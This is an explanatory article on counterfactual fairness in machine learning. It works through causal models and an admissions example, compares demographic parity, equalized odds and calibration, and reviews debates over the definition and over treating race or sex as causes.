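# Counterfactual fairness: the criterion, the causal knowledge it needs, and its approximations

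## Causal models, counterfactuals and group measures of fairness

A prediction about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another protected group, such as another race or sex. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) introduced this criterion in *Counterfactual Fairness* for the machine-learning systems that insurers, lenders, employers and police forces use, because these systems are trained on past decisions that may have been unfair.

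Nobody can observe how the same person would have fared in another group. The criterion therefore depends on a causal model, a set of assumptions about how the recorded facts about a person came about. Some of those assumptions cannot be checked against any data. Most other measures of fairness don't need a causal model. They compare the predictions that groups receive, and anyone who has the records can compute these measures.

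### An admissions example

Suppose a college wants to predict which applicants will pass their first year. It knows each applicant's score on an entrance test and which of two social groups the applicant comes from. The group is the protected attribute, A, a characteristic that is not supposed to influence the prediction; here it is either 0 or 1. The test score is the feature, X. A real college would have many features, and X would stand for all of them together. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the applicant passes and 0 otherwise. The predictor, Ŷ, is the college's forecast of Y. The background variables, U, are unrecorded things that affect the score, such as talent or a bad night's sleep before the test. By definition, no recorded variable causes them.

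A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the example, A and U each have arrows to both X and Y. The arrow from A to X is there perhaps because group 1 has worse schools. If the college bases its forecast on the test score, there is also an arrow from X to Ŷ. No path along the arrows may return to the variable it started from. The descendants of a variable are the variables it causes, directly or through others, so X, Y and Ŷ are descendants of A, but U is not.

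The arrows in a causal graph are claims about causes, and statistics alone do not establish them. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a graph linking the season, rain, a lawn sprinkler and a slippery pavement. One can reverse arrows so that the slippery pavement causes the rain, and the graph still implies exactly the same statistical independences.

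A structural equation adds the amounts. For the test score, let it be

X = 60 − 10A + U.

An applicant from group 0 with U = 0 scores 60. Being in group 1 lowers the score by ten points, and U moves each applicant's score up or down from there. The right-hand side of the equation determines the left, but not the reverse. We can rearrange the equation as U = X − 60 + 10A, but adding marks to an applicant's test does not make them more talented. The outcome Y has its own equation, with further background variables such as an illness in the spring.

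A structural causal model consists of the graph, the equations and a probability distribution for the background variables. Kusner and colleagues write it as a triple (U, V, F), where U is the set of background variables, V the set of observable variables and F the set of functions that produce V. Once the background variables have values, the equations determine the values of the observable ones. The textbook *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) therefore treats each value of U as a single individual, with that value representing everything that distinguishes the person from others.

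An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant. The notation do(A = 0) means that A is set to 0 for everyone, whatever its value would otherwise have been. The change affects only the variable's descendants. Kaddour and colleagues illustrate the difference between intervening and observing with an espresso machine. The barometer reading is a good guide to the boiler pressure, but breaking the barometer and forcing its reading to zero leaves the pressure unchanged. People dispute whether anything in the world corresponds to do(A = 0) when A is race or sex, but the mathematical operation is defined either way.

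### Computing a counterfactual

A counterfactual is the value a variable would have taken for the same person had another variable been different. Take an applicant from group 1 who scored 55. What would she have scored had she belonged to group 0? Pearl, Glymour and Jewell set out a procedure with three steps:

1. Abduction: use the evidence to work out U. Since 55 = 60 − 10 + U, her U is 5.
2. Action: change the model so that A = 0, and leave the equation for X alone.
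3. Prediction: compute X in the changed model with her own U. The result is 60 − 0 + 5 = 65.

This is a statement about her because U is held at 5. An applicant from group 0 who also scored 55 has U = −5, so under this model he is a weaker candidate for whom the same mark was easier to get. Comparing the two would not show what would have happened to her had she been in group 0. If the college forecasts a pass for anyone with 60 or more, her forecast is a fail, but it would have been a pass had she been in group 0. Counterfactual fairness does not allow a forecast to depend on group in this way.

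The figure of 65 depends on the assumed equation. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026), which works through a similar calculation for nationality and income in fraud detection, notes that a different graph or equation would give a different counterfactual. If membership of group 1 lowers the score by five points instead of ten, the applicant's U is 0 and her counterfactual score is 60. If there is no arrow from A to X, her counterfactual score is 55, the same as her actual score.

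Often the evidence does not determine U, and abduction then gives a probability distribution over its possible values. Suppose U is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 5, and the college knows only that an applicant from group 1 scored at least 50. The three values correspond to scores of 40, 50 and 55, so the evidence rules out the first and leaves the other two equally likely. The remaining steps give a counterfactual score of 60 or 65, each with probability 1/2.

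### Three levels of causal question

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose framework this is, sorts questions about causes into a hierarchy. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, labels its levels association, intervention and counterfactuals, and pairs them with the activities of seeing, doing and imagining. In the admissions example the questions are:

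- Association: how do the scores of applicants from group 1 compare with those of applicants from group 0?
- Intervention: what would the average score be if every applicant belonged to group 0?
- Counterfactual: what would the applicant who scored 55 have scored had she belonged to group 0?

Pearl's central claim about the hierarchy is that information from one level is not, in general, enough to answer a question from a higher one. Suppose weaker students from group 1 tend not to apply, so that U averages 4 among applicants from group 1 and 0 among those from group 0. The average scores are then 54 in group 1 and 60 in group 0, a gap of six points. But moving everyone in group 1 to group 0 would raise their scores by ten points. We can compute the six-point gap from the records, but we need some causal knowledge to work out the ten-point effect.

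The step from intervention to counterfactual is harder still. A perfect experiment might establish that membership of group 1 lowers the average score by ten points. It could not show whether everyone loses ten points or half the group loses twenty and the rest lose none, because, as Pearl observes, an experimenter cannot rerun the trial on the same people without the treatment. A complete structural causal model is difficult to obtain, but it can be used to answer questions at all three levels of the causal hierarchy. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) includes this point in its definition of the hierarchy.

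### Measures that need no causal model

The simplest proposal for a fair predictor is fairness through unawareness, which leaves the protected attribute out of the inputs. It fails because other features often carry the same information. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call these features "redundant encodings". If a college removes an applicant's group but keeps their home address, the address may still carry most of the information about the group. In the example, A affects even the test score, since group 1 loses ten points on it.

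Three other measures look at the predictions themselves. The table gives invented results for 100 applicants from each group.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Passed the year (Y = 1) | 50 | 20 |
| Passed, and the college had predicted a pass | 40 | 16 |
| Failed the year (Y = 0) | 50 | 80 |
| Failed, but the college had predicted a pass | 10 | 16 |
| All predicted passes (Ŷ = 1) | 50 | 32 |

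*Demographic parity* requires predictions to have the same distribution in every protected group. In symbols, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). The college violates it by predicting 50 passes in one group and 32 in the other. Hardt and colleagues repeat two older objections. The first is that a college could satisfy demographic parity by picking the strong candidates from one group and an equal number of weak ones from the other. The second is that it forbids even a perfect forecast when the groups' actual pass rates differ.

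*Equalized odds*, which Hardt and colleagues proposed instead, compares the groups' rates of positive predictions among people with the same actual outcome: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1. The college's predictions satisfy it. Among those who passed, the college had predicted a pass for 80% in both groups (40 of 50, and 16 of 20), the true positive rate. Among those who failed, it had predicted a pass for 20% in both groups (10 of 50, and 16 of 80), the false positive rate. A perfect forecast always satisfies equalized odds.

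*Calibration* turns the condition round. Among people who received the same prediction, the actual outcome should be equally frequent in every group. Here the college does badly: 80% of the predicted passes in group 0 did pass, against 50% in group 1. (For a numerical risk score many writers ask for more, namely that of the people with a score of 0.7, about 70% should turn out positive in each group.)

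Equalized odds and calibration both treat the recorded outcome as accurate. In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), who also proposed counterfactual fairness, regard this as a major limitation. If the police are more willing to decide that members of a minority have broken their parole, the record of violations is biased, and a predictor can reproduce that bias while satisfying either measure.

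### Why the group measures conflict

With these pass rates, the college could not adjust its forecasts to satisfy all three measures. If a group has pass rate p, true positive rate T and false positive rate F, the share of the group with a predicted pass is pT + (1 − p)F. Under equalized odds, T and F are the same for both groups, so the two shares differ by the gap in pass rates multiplied by (T − F). In the table that is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, which accounts for the difference between 50 and 32. Demographic parity requires this product to be zero, so either the groups pass at equal rates or T equals F, in which case the forecast contains no information about who will pass.

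Calibration is no easier to add. In group 0, 80% of those with a predicted pass and 20% of those with a predicted fail went on to pass. For each forecast to have the same pass rate in group 1, where only 20 people in 100 pass, the college would have to predict a fail for every applicant in that group. It would then miss all 20 who pass, and its predictions would violate equalized odds.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score can be calibrated within each group and also have equal averages for the two groups' positive cases and for their negative cases only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates (shares of positive outcomes). Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a short proof that when base rates differ, no informative but imperfect score satisfies any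 two of demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration.

These theorems concern exact equality, and the conflict can be milder in practice. Bell and Bynum (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, found that if one tolerates a small margin of error, many models have roughly equal false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy of positive predictions across groups, even where base rates differ moderately. This does not help much in a case like the one in the table, where one group passes two and a half times as often as the other.

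Researchers on educational and employment tests ran into this conflict in the 1960s and 1970s, as Matsui Smola and Smola recount. It returned in 2016 in a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had marked Black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the developer, answered that the score was calibrated. Both were right about the numbers, but because the groups' recorded reoffending rates differed, no imperfect score could have satisfied both sides.

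Causal definitions of fairness appeared the following year. By then Hardt and colleagues had also shown that all measures of this kind, including their own, can fail to distinguish two situations that differ in ways that matter to our sense of fairness, because both produce identical statistics. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) wrote that the field might seem to have reached "an impasse", and proposed to argue instead about which assumptions to make about the process that generates the data. They based their own criteria on causal graphs and interventions, and deliberately avoided claims about individuals, which they considered a delicate matter. Kusner and colleagues moved to the third level, counterfactuals. They argued that an average effect of zero could hide strong discrimination that harms half the population and benefits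 the other half.

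## What counterfactual fairness requires

Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if it satisfies one equation for every group a and every set of features x:

P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a).

The equation must hold for every possible prediction y and every value a′ that A could take. (The 2017 paper writes A ← a as a subscript to Ŷ. The lighter notation here comes from Loftus and colleagues.)

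- X = x, A = a, after the bar, is the person's actual record. It is the evidence for the abduction step, and it is the same on both sides.
- U is a capital letter because the record may leave the background variables uncertain. The probabilities range over the values of U that remain possible.
- Ŷ(a, U) is the prediction with A at its actual value, so the left-hand side describes the prediction the person really receives.
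- Ŷ(a′, U) is the prediction for the same background variables when A is a′ instead, with all the changes to the person's features that this brings about.

A prediction is counterfactually fair if, given everything on a person's record, it has the same distribution in the actual world as in a world where she belonged to another group and everything that her group membership does not cause stayed the same.

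The applicant from group 1 who scored 55 would have scored 65 in group 0. With a pass mark of 60, the probability of a forecast pass is therefore 0 on the left-hand side and 1 on the right, and one such applicant makes the rule unfair. If the college instead forecasts a pass for anyone whose U is at least 0, the pass mark is 60 in group 0 and 50 in group 1, because U = X − 60 + 10A. Her U is 5 in both worlds, so her forecast is a pass in both. Every other applicant's U, and therefore their forecast, is also the same in both worlds, so this rule is fair, but the college needs to know each applicant's group to apply it.

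The definition does not require predictions to be accurate. A college could satisfy it by flipping a coin for each applicant, as Silva (2024) points out in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Silva, who co-wrote the original paper, describes the criterion as a filter on the information a predictor may use. Within that limit, the designer can make the predictor as accurate as possible.

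### Using only what A does not cause

Kusner and colleagues' Lemma 1 gives a simple recipe: any function of the non-descendants of A is counterfactually fair.

The proof follows the three steps for computing a counterfactual. Let W be a variable that A does not cause. Abduction gives the same distribution for U on both sides of the equation, because the evidence is the same. Action changes only the value of A. Prediction computes W from equations that contain neither A nor any of its descendants, so each value of U produces the same W whether A is a or a′. The same holds jointly for several such variables, and therefore for any function of them.

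In the admissions example, the test score is a descendant of A, but U is not. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) restates the idea in terms of the graph. The predictor is added as a node, and it must not be a descendant of A, even if the outcome Y is.

The condition in the lemma is sufficient but not necessary. A predictor can use a descendant of A and still be counterfactually fair if A's influence cancels out, as in the rule with two pass marks, where adding 10A to the score undoes the ten-point loss. Fawkes and Evans (2023) give another example in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*. Suppose A adds either 0 or 2 to a feature, and a background variable adds either 0 or 1. Changing A changes the feature but not whether it is even, so a predictor that uses only whether the feature is even is counterfactually fair.

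Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, turned cancellation into a general method. They compute each person's features under every value of A and combine them with a function that ignores their order, such as the average. Our applicant has an actual score of 55 and a counterfactual score of 65, which average to 60. If she had been in group 0, the two scores would have been swapped and the average would still be 60. Zuo and colleagues prove that any predictor trained on such combinations, together with U, is counterfactually fair. In this example the average is always 55 + U, so it adds no information to U.

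Without a causal model to compute U or the missing scores, cancellation happens rarely and only by chance. Fawkes and Evans prove that when all variables are discrete, the only fair functions of the recorded features in almost all causal models are functions of the non-descendants of A. If A affects every feature, the only fair function is a constant, which gives everyone the same prediction. This restriction is serious because race and sex plausibly affect nearly everything an institution records about a person.

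### Average effects and matched comparisons

It would be easier to require only that changing A has no effect on average:

P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 0)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 1)).

Loftus and colleagues construct a case where this holds but every person's prediction depends on their group. To adapt their case to the college, suppose half the applicants prefer arts and half prefer sciences, group does not influence this preference, and the college forecasts as follows.

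| | If in group 0 | If in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers arts | Pass | Fail |
| Prefers sciences | Fail | Pass |

Half the applicants would be forecast to pass if everyone were in group 0, and half if everyone were in group 1. The average effect of group membership is zero, but moving any applicant to the other group reverses that applicant's forecast. If the preference is recorded, the rule is counterfactually unfair to every applicant. Kusner and colleagues argue that saying no such balancing occurs in practice would itself be a counterfactual claim "in disguise".

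An auditor could catch this college by comparing applicants who have the same preference, because group does not affect preference. This method fails for a feature that A does affect, such as the test score. Kusner and colleagues show why with the equation X = A + U.

Suppose X is 3 for two people, one with A = 1 and the other with A = 0. The first has U = 2 and the second U = 3. Let the predictor be Ŷ = λU, where λ is any number other than zero. The two people get predictions of 2λ and 3λ, so at the same X there is a gap between the groups. In general, the comparison

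E[Ŷ | do(A = a), X = x] − E[Ŷ | do(A = a′), X = x]

comes to λ(x − a) − λ(x − a′) = λ(a′ − a). Yet the predictor is counterfactually fair. Changing A for either person leaves their own U alone, so the counterfactual difference is λU − λU = 0. A predictor equal to λX would pass the matched comparison and fail the counterfactual one.

The same person would not in general have the same X under both values of A, so holding X fixed while A varies means comparing different people. Silva calls this contrast "non-sensical" as a measure of an effect on anyone. A counterfactually fair system can therefore rightly give different predictions to two applicants from different groups with identical records, which is awkward to explain to the public.

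### Two examples: red cars and arrest records

Kusner and colleagues illustrate the criterion with a car insurer that wants to predict accident rates. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race are more likely to drive red cars too, but are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. So A and U both have arrows to X, the red car, and only U has an arrow to Y, the accident rate. In linear form,

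X = αA + βU and Y = γU.

Suppose the insurer leaves race out and fits a regression of accidents on X alone. Apart from a constant, the prediction is λX, with

λ = βγv_U / (α²v_A + β²v_U),

where v_A and v_U are the variances of A and U. If α, β and γ are all 1 and the variances are equal, λ is 1/2. A driver with A = 1 then has a predicted accident rate half a unit higher than the same driver would have had with A = 0, purely because of a taste in cars that has nothing to do with driving. Everyone's accident rate was unaffected by race until the insurer's formula introduced the link.

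If the insurer includes race, the regression gives X a coefficient of γ/β and A a coefficient of −αγ/β. The prediction is

Ŷ = (γ/β)(αA + βU) − (αγ/β)A = γU,

and race has cancelled out. Knowing a driver's race allows the insurer to separate the part of the preference for red cars that comes from aggression from the part that doesn't. Kusner and colleagues add that no predictor using X alone could be fair here unless it were constant. This is slightly too strong, given Fawkes and Evans's example of the even numbers, but exceptions of that sort would be of no use to an insurer.

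Including race does not always help. In a second example, a city wants to predict crime to decide where to send its police. Its data give each resident's race A, neighbourhood X and arrest record Y. Race affects neighbourhood because housing is segregated. Neighbourhood affects the arrest record because some neighbourhoods have more police, who make more arrests there. U stands for the social and economic conditions and police practices that influence both where people live and whether they are arrested. People of different races are equally likely to break the law.

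The only change to the graph is an arrow from X to Y, so that Y = γU + θX. A regression on neighbourhood and race now reproduces the arrest record perfectly, but its prediction contains the term αθA because arrests depend on race. The admissions example has the same problem, because A has its own arrow to Y in that graph.

Equality of opportunity, the half of equalized odds that concerns true positive rates, does not protect the city's residents, because it assumes the arrest record is accurate. Kusner and colleagues propose modelling the differences in enforcement with U and predicting from U instead of from neighbourhood. This prediction would leave out only the part of the arrest record that race produced, and it would still not measure crime, because U includes police practices.

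### Departing from the recorded outcome

In the insurance example, the prediction depended on the protected attribute but the outcome did not. In the policing example, the outcome itself depends on race, so counterfactual fairness requires predictions that depart from it. This is the main difference from equalized odds, since a perfect forecast always satisfies equalized odds but is counterfactually unfair if A causes Y.

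Kusner and colleagues use the example of a loan, where Y is whether the client will default. Suppose some employers are prejudiced and hire a qualified applicant only if she belongs to the favoured group. Unemployment makes default more likely, so her group is a cause of her default, though she had no control over it and the bank played no part in it. The bank's forecast may be correct, but it passes the employer's prejudice on to her. Kusner and colleagues therefore want the bank to predict the part of Y that A does not cause. They look for the function of non-descendants of A that comes closest to Y, and describe this as projecting Y "into the space of fair decisions".

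They argue that this also deals with the conflict between equality of opportunity and calibration, which arises only when Y and A are associated. If A and Y have no common cause, the association exists because A causes Y. They say we should not then want to base decisions on Y at all, which makes the incompatibility of two measures defined in terms of Y "irrelevant". Loftus and colleagues add that if no causal path connects A and Y, a predictor built from non-descendants of A satisfies both equalized odds and calibration.

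The mathematical conflict remains, however. In the college example, 50 of 100 applicants pass in group 0 and 20 of 100 in group 1. If U has the same distribution in both groups, a college that uses U alone might predict 50 passes in each. If 40 of the 50 predicted passes are correct in group 0, that is 80%. In group 1 at most 20 of the 50 can be correct, or 40%, because only 20 applicants pass. The predictions are badly calibrated and also violate equalized odds. Choosing counterfactual fairness means giving up these measures on the moral ground that a disadvantage people did not choose should not count against them. The conflict still matters to someone who thinks a lender may take the real risk of default into account. The argument also relies on A and Y having no common cause, which Kusner and colleagues expect of demographic attributes but do not show.

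Silva takes seriously the objection that acting on a counterfactually fair prediction can expose people to real risks. A student admitted on such a prediction may still face the hardships that lowered her test score, and a borrower may still end up in debt. Silva suggests that an institution can use ordinary predictions to screen out extreme cases and then rank the remaining candidates by the fair ones. Governments, charities and universities could also take on more of the burden of failure, for example by subsidising riskier loans or making it easy for a struggling student to transfer.

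### Is the definition about individuals?

Kusner and colleagues describe counterfactual fairness as a definition at the level of the individual. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, object that it is ambiguous. It could mean that Ŷ(a, u) = Ŷ(a′, u) for every individual value u. Or it could mean that two probabilities are equal among all the people who share a record, in which case U should not appear in the formula. They prove that the difference between those probabilities is

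Σ [Ŷ(a, u) − Ŷ(a′, u)] P(u | x, a),

summed over u. This is an average of the individual differences, each weighted by how likely that u is given the record. Positive and negative differences can cancel.

Suppose the college with the arts and science applicants has no record of their preference, and an admissions officer learns it at interview. Among applicants with the same record, half would go from pass to fail if they were in the other group and half from fail to pass, so both sides of the equation are 1/2. The example that Loftus and colleagues used against average effects then satisfies the 2017 definition. Fawkes and Evans use essentially the same construction to prove that equal distributions do not guarantee equal outcomes for each person.

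Silva replies that the capital U always meant a random variable, and that the definition is the version with probabilities. Silva says the notation was meant to match the algorithm, which draws values of U, and blames some of the confusion on Pearl, who uses u both for a value of the background variables and as a label for a person. Silva still considers the definition individual because it compares the same people across two worlds, rather than different people who have the same X. Silva grants that the equation can hold while individual predictions differ, but only in "essentially useless scenarios", such as a predictor that draws its random noise from a separate source in each world. Kusner and colleagues had considered requiring the two predictions to be equal with probability 1, but they rejected this stricter version as less elegant and doubted that such independent noise was unfair.

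For a computer program that calculates its prediction from A and X, Silva is right in practice. Once the record is known, the program's prediction is certain. If it is a fail, the probability of a fail is 1 on the left-hand side, so it must also be 1 on the right-hand side, and there is nothing to average. Fawkes and Evans prove this equivalence for any prediction that is a function of the recorded inputs. But human decisions, such as the admissions officer's, often depend on things that nobody recorded, and the equation can then miss discrimination even when it affects every applicant. Plečko and Bareinboim focus largely on detecting discrimination in existing decisions. Silva answers that the criterion was meant for designing new predictors.

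Researchers still write the definition both ways. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the criterion to sets of predictions and uses the individual version, which conditions on U = u.

### Must the causes of a protected attribute be protected too?

A person's race depends on their mother's race. If only the person's own race is protected, the mother's race is a non-descendant of A, and by Lemma 1 a lender may use it. Kusner and colleagues noticed this and wrote that anyone who finds it counterintuitive should blame the choice of protected attributes, not the definition. They added that one should "typically" expect the set to include the causes of its members, a property they called ancestral closure.

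Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, took this as "an explicit requirement" of counterfactual fairness, because otherwise a lender could discriminate by the race of an applicant's mother. Plečko and Bareinboim read it the same way but objected that the requirement was too strict. Race and place of residence, for instance, may be correlated because of historical processes that no dataset records, and a model with ancestral closure cannot represent such correlations. The question matters because Fawkes and colleagues' main criticism concerns causal models that combine ancestral closure with independent background variables.

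Silva says that ancestral closure was never a fundamental property of the criterion. People must choose the protected attributes before they apply the definition. That choice is a value judgement, and a causal graph may lead them to reconsider it. The passage on ancestral closure came out of a discussion with reviewers in 2017, and Silva accepts responsibility for its confusing wording.

The texts support Silva. The equation takes A as given and does not include its causes, and "typically" does not express a requirement. Loftus and colleagues had also said in 2018 that if a common cause of A and the prediction seems unfair, that cause should be declared protected too. But the danger Fawkes and colleagues describe is real. A lender who rejected applicants because of their mother's race would satisfy counterfactual fairness with respect to the applicants' own race. The criterion would rule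 this out only if the mother's race were also declared protected.

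## What it means to change a person's race or sex

In the admissions example, changing an applicant's group means replacing a 1 with a 0 in an equation, but for a real person someone has to decide what the 0 stands for. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) gives the example of Bob, a Black defendant whom a judge or an algorithm has rated as likely to reoffend. The rating draws on where he has lived, his jobs, and his arrests and convictions. It is counterfactually fair if he would have received the same rating had he been White.

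Changing Bob's race to White could mean that he was born to White parents, that his parents were born to White parents, or that something changed further back. It is also unclear whether the White parents would have raised him in the same majority-Black neighbourhood or in a majority-White one, and whether he would have had the same education and income. Anthis and Veitch find no established answer in philosophy, epidemiology or machine learning, and they don't attempt one. They regard this ambiguity as harder to deal with than uncertainty about the causal graph, for which researchers at least have technical methods.

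### Choosing the alternative life

Whether a rule treats someone fairly can depend on which meaning is chosen. Suppose that members of group 1 lose ten points on the entrance test, seven from growing up in neighbourhoods with worse schools and three from the way teachers treat them in any school. The applicant who scored 55 would have scored 58 if changing her group means that she was born to a group 0 family in the same street, and 65 if it means that she also grew up where group 0 families usually live. With a pass mark of 60, the college's forecast would change only under the second meaning, so the rule treats her fairly only under the first.

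The choice also determines what a predictor may use. On the first reading, her neighbourhood is not a descendant of A, so Kusner and colleagues' Lemma 1 allows a lender to use it, even though it may be correlated with A for historical reasons. On the second reading, it is a descendant, and the lemma does not cover it. The formula for counterfactual fairness works with either reading, so a lender that wants to use neighbourhoods could choose the first.

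Courts still ask questions of this kind. Anthis and Veitch cite two US Supreme Court cases. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Court applied a test of "but-for causation". In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), it held that a disparity between groups was not enough and required evidence that race had played a part in the decision. Judges' language usually implies a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, although they do not write down causal models.

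### The objection from social categories

Some statisticians deny that race can be a cause at all. Donald Rubin and Paul Holland, who developed a formal account of causation modelled on experiments, held that there is "no causation without manipulation". On this view, a cause has to be something one could do to a person, such as giving them a drug, and nobody can do that with race. The timing of the change is also a problem. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) explains that the comedian's education, speech and humour all developed while he lived as a Black man in the United States, so one cannot make him white at the age of 23 without also changing much of what happened before.

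It can be meaningful to ask what would happen if a person's race or sex were different, even if nobody can change it in practice. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl calls the slogan about manipulation a dogma that has led some researchers to avoid describing race or sex as causes. Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, argues that explaining racial discrimination requires assuming that race is a cause. Kohler-Hausmann agrees that the practical difficulty is not decisive, but she objects to what one must assume about race for even an imagined experiment to make sense.

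Kohler-Hausmann starts from social constructivism, the view that racial categories come from history, not biology. Slavery, immigration law and segregation turned certain physical features into signs of social position. On this view, to be Black in America is to occupy that position, with the opportunities, treatment and meanings that go with it, and skin colour is only the sign. But measuring the effect of race alone requires changing race while the person otherwise stays the same. If the social position must also stay the same, only the sign is left to change. An employer who disliked only the sign would be like one who disliked freckles, which would be irrational and perhaps unkind but would not explain why a state needs constitutional amendments and government agencies to prevent it. She concludes that this kind of experiment cannot isolate race, because nothing remains of race once everything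 else has been removed. She compares it to asking for the effect of being Germany instead of Uruguay after setting aside each country's history, institutions, culture and language.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the argument to causal graphs, including those used in counterfactual fairness. They distinguish what causes a thing from what makes it up. When a rock thrown at a window causes it to break, the throw and the break are separate events, one before the other. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule rather than cause it in this way.

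Their main example is religion. Suppose a graph has arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing in papal infallibility. Causal graphs assume modularity, meaning that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that one could alter without disturbing the others. Under that assumption, we could send all Catholics to a synagogue on Saturdays instead of Mass on Sundays and leave the rest of the graph unchanged. But a religion whose members all did this would no longer be Catholicism as we know it. Attending Mass is part of what being Catholic is, so an arrow from "Catholic" to attending Mass misdescribes the relation as causal.

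Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the same is true of sex. They discuss a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. Pearl's diagram of this has one arrow from sex to admission and another path through choice of department. For Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, people's association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means as a social status. If we removed all such patterns, they argue, the remaining arrow from sex to admission would be no more troubling than an arrow from attached earlobes to admission. An admissions officer might reject people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This would be wrong, but it would not be wrong in the distinctive way that sex discrimination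 is, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. They propose drawing "constitutive diagrams" of the social facts that make up a category before debating what fairness towards it requires.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask which theory of race counterfactual fairness could rely on. If races do not exist, as racial sceptics believe, there is nothing to vary. Constructivists keep the category to fight injustice, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that one can vary it apart from that purpose. This leaves the theory that race is an inherited biological trait, which they reject as scientifically outdated. They add that somebody has to choose which imagined worlds are similar enough to ours to count, and that nobody can make this choice neutrally. They recommend that designers answer a list of questions before using counterfactuals,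 such as what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it, and what justifies keeping almost everything else about a person fixed.

### What the replies establish

Part of this criticism is mistaken, because Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what A does not cause. Bob's address, jobs and criminal record may all change with his race, whereas Kasirzadeh and Smart write that counterfactual fairness assumes a person's other features stay the same. A blog post, *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023), makes a similar complaint about Pearl's statement that a discrimination case depends on how the employer would have treated an employee of another race who was identical in every other respect. The complaint is fair against that statement, but it does not apply to counterfactual fairness, which lets the consequences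 of race change along with it.

The objection based on the distinction between causes and constituents is harder to answer, because counterfactual fairness has to separate a person's race from the background variables U, which stay fixed. Kusner and colleagues reply that variables such as race and sex are translations of complex events. An intervention on A is "a notational shortcut" for a set of more specific interventions, each of which may be possible even if nobody could carry them all out together. They consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes, because plausible causal chains from race to outcomes allow us to claim that unfairness is real. They cite Glymour and Glymour's 2014 commentary *Race and Sex Are Causes*, a reply to the epidemiologists VanderWeele and Robinson, who had written that there were no reasonable hypothetical interventions on race.

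Silva calls the objection an "old favorite zombie". In Silva's summary, it says that because race has many constituent aspects and no single intervention obviously controls all of them, we cannot speak of any meaningful aspect of race as a cause. Silva is right that this conclusion does not follow. If a bank refused a family a mortgage because they were Black, and the children went to a worse school as a result, we can say that race was a cause of their schooling without isolating some essence of race.

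Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that we can easily imagine a single Catholic who never goes to Mass, but they see a difficulty when the change affects the category itself. Counterfactual fairness imagines a different race or sex for one person and leaves the rest of society alone. If one woman who applied to Berkeley had been a man, people would still have associated mathematics with men. Modularity is therefore a more serious problem for methods that vary one influence of sex while holding the others fixed than for a criterion that changes them together.

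None of these replies settles what to do about Bob. If changing his race is shorthand for a set of specific changes, somebody has to list them. Two modellers who agree about every causal chain in his life could still give him different counterfactual ratings if only one of them lists his parents' neighbourhood. Some disputes about what belongs in U are also disputes about what race is. A person's dialect might be an effect of race, a part of it, or a separate fact, and we could not decide which by gathering more data on causes. The critics have shown that "had he been White" has no single meaning until somebody specifies one, and that specifying it requires judgements about society and morality, but not that a specified version is meaningless.

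*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) proposes treating race as a high-level summary of more detailed features and requiring the modeller to state which combinations of features count as which race. Race can then appear as a cause in the model, and anyone who disagrees about what race consists of can dispute the stated rule.

Kohler-Hausmann also argues that even when a counterfactual is clear, a difference in treatment does not settle whether there was discrimination. Suppose a man and a woman with the same résumé apply for a job, both wearing the same skirt, and the employer prefers the woman. Whether this is sex discrimination depends on what employers may fairly expect of people's clothes, given what people currently expect men and women to wear. Counterfactual fairness leaves less room for such an argument, because declaring sex a protected attribute rules out any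 influence of sex on the prediction.

### Changing only what the decision-maker perceives

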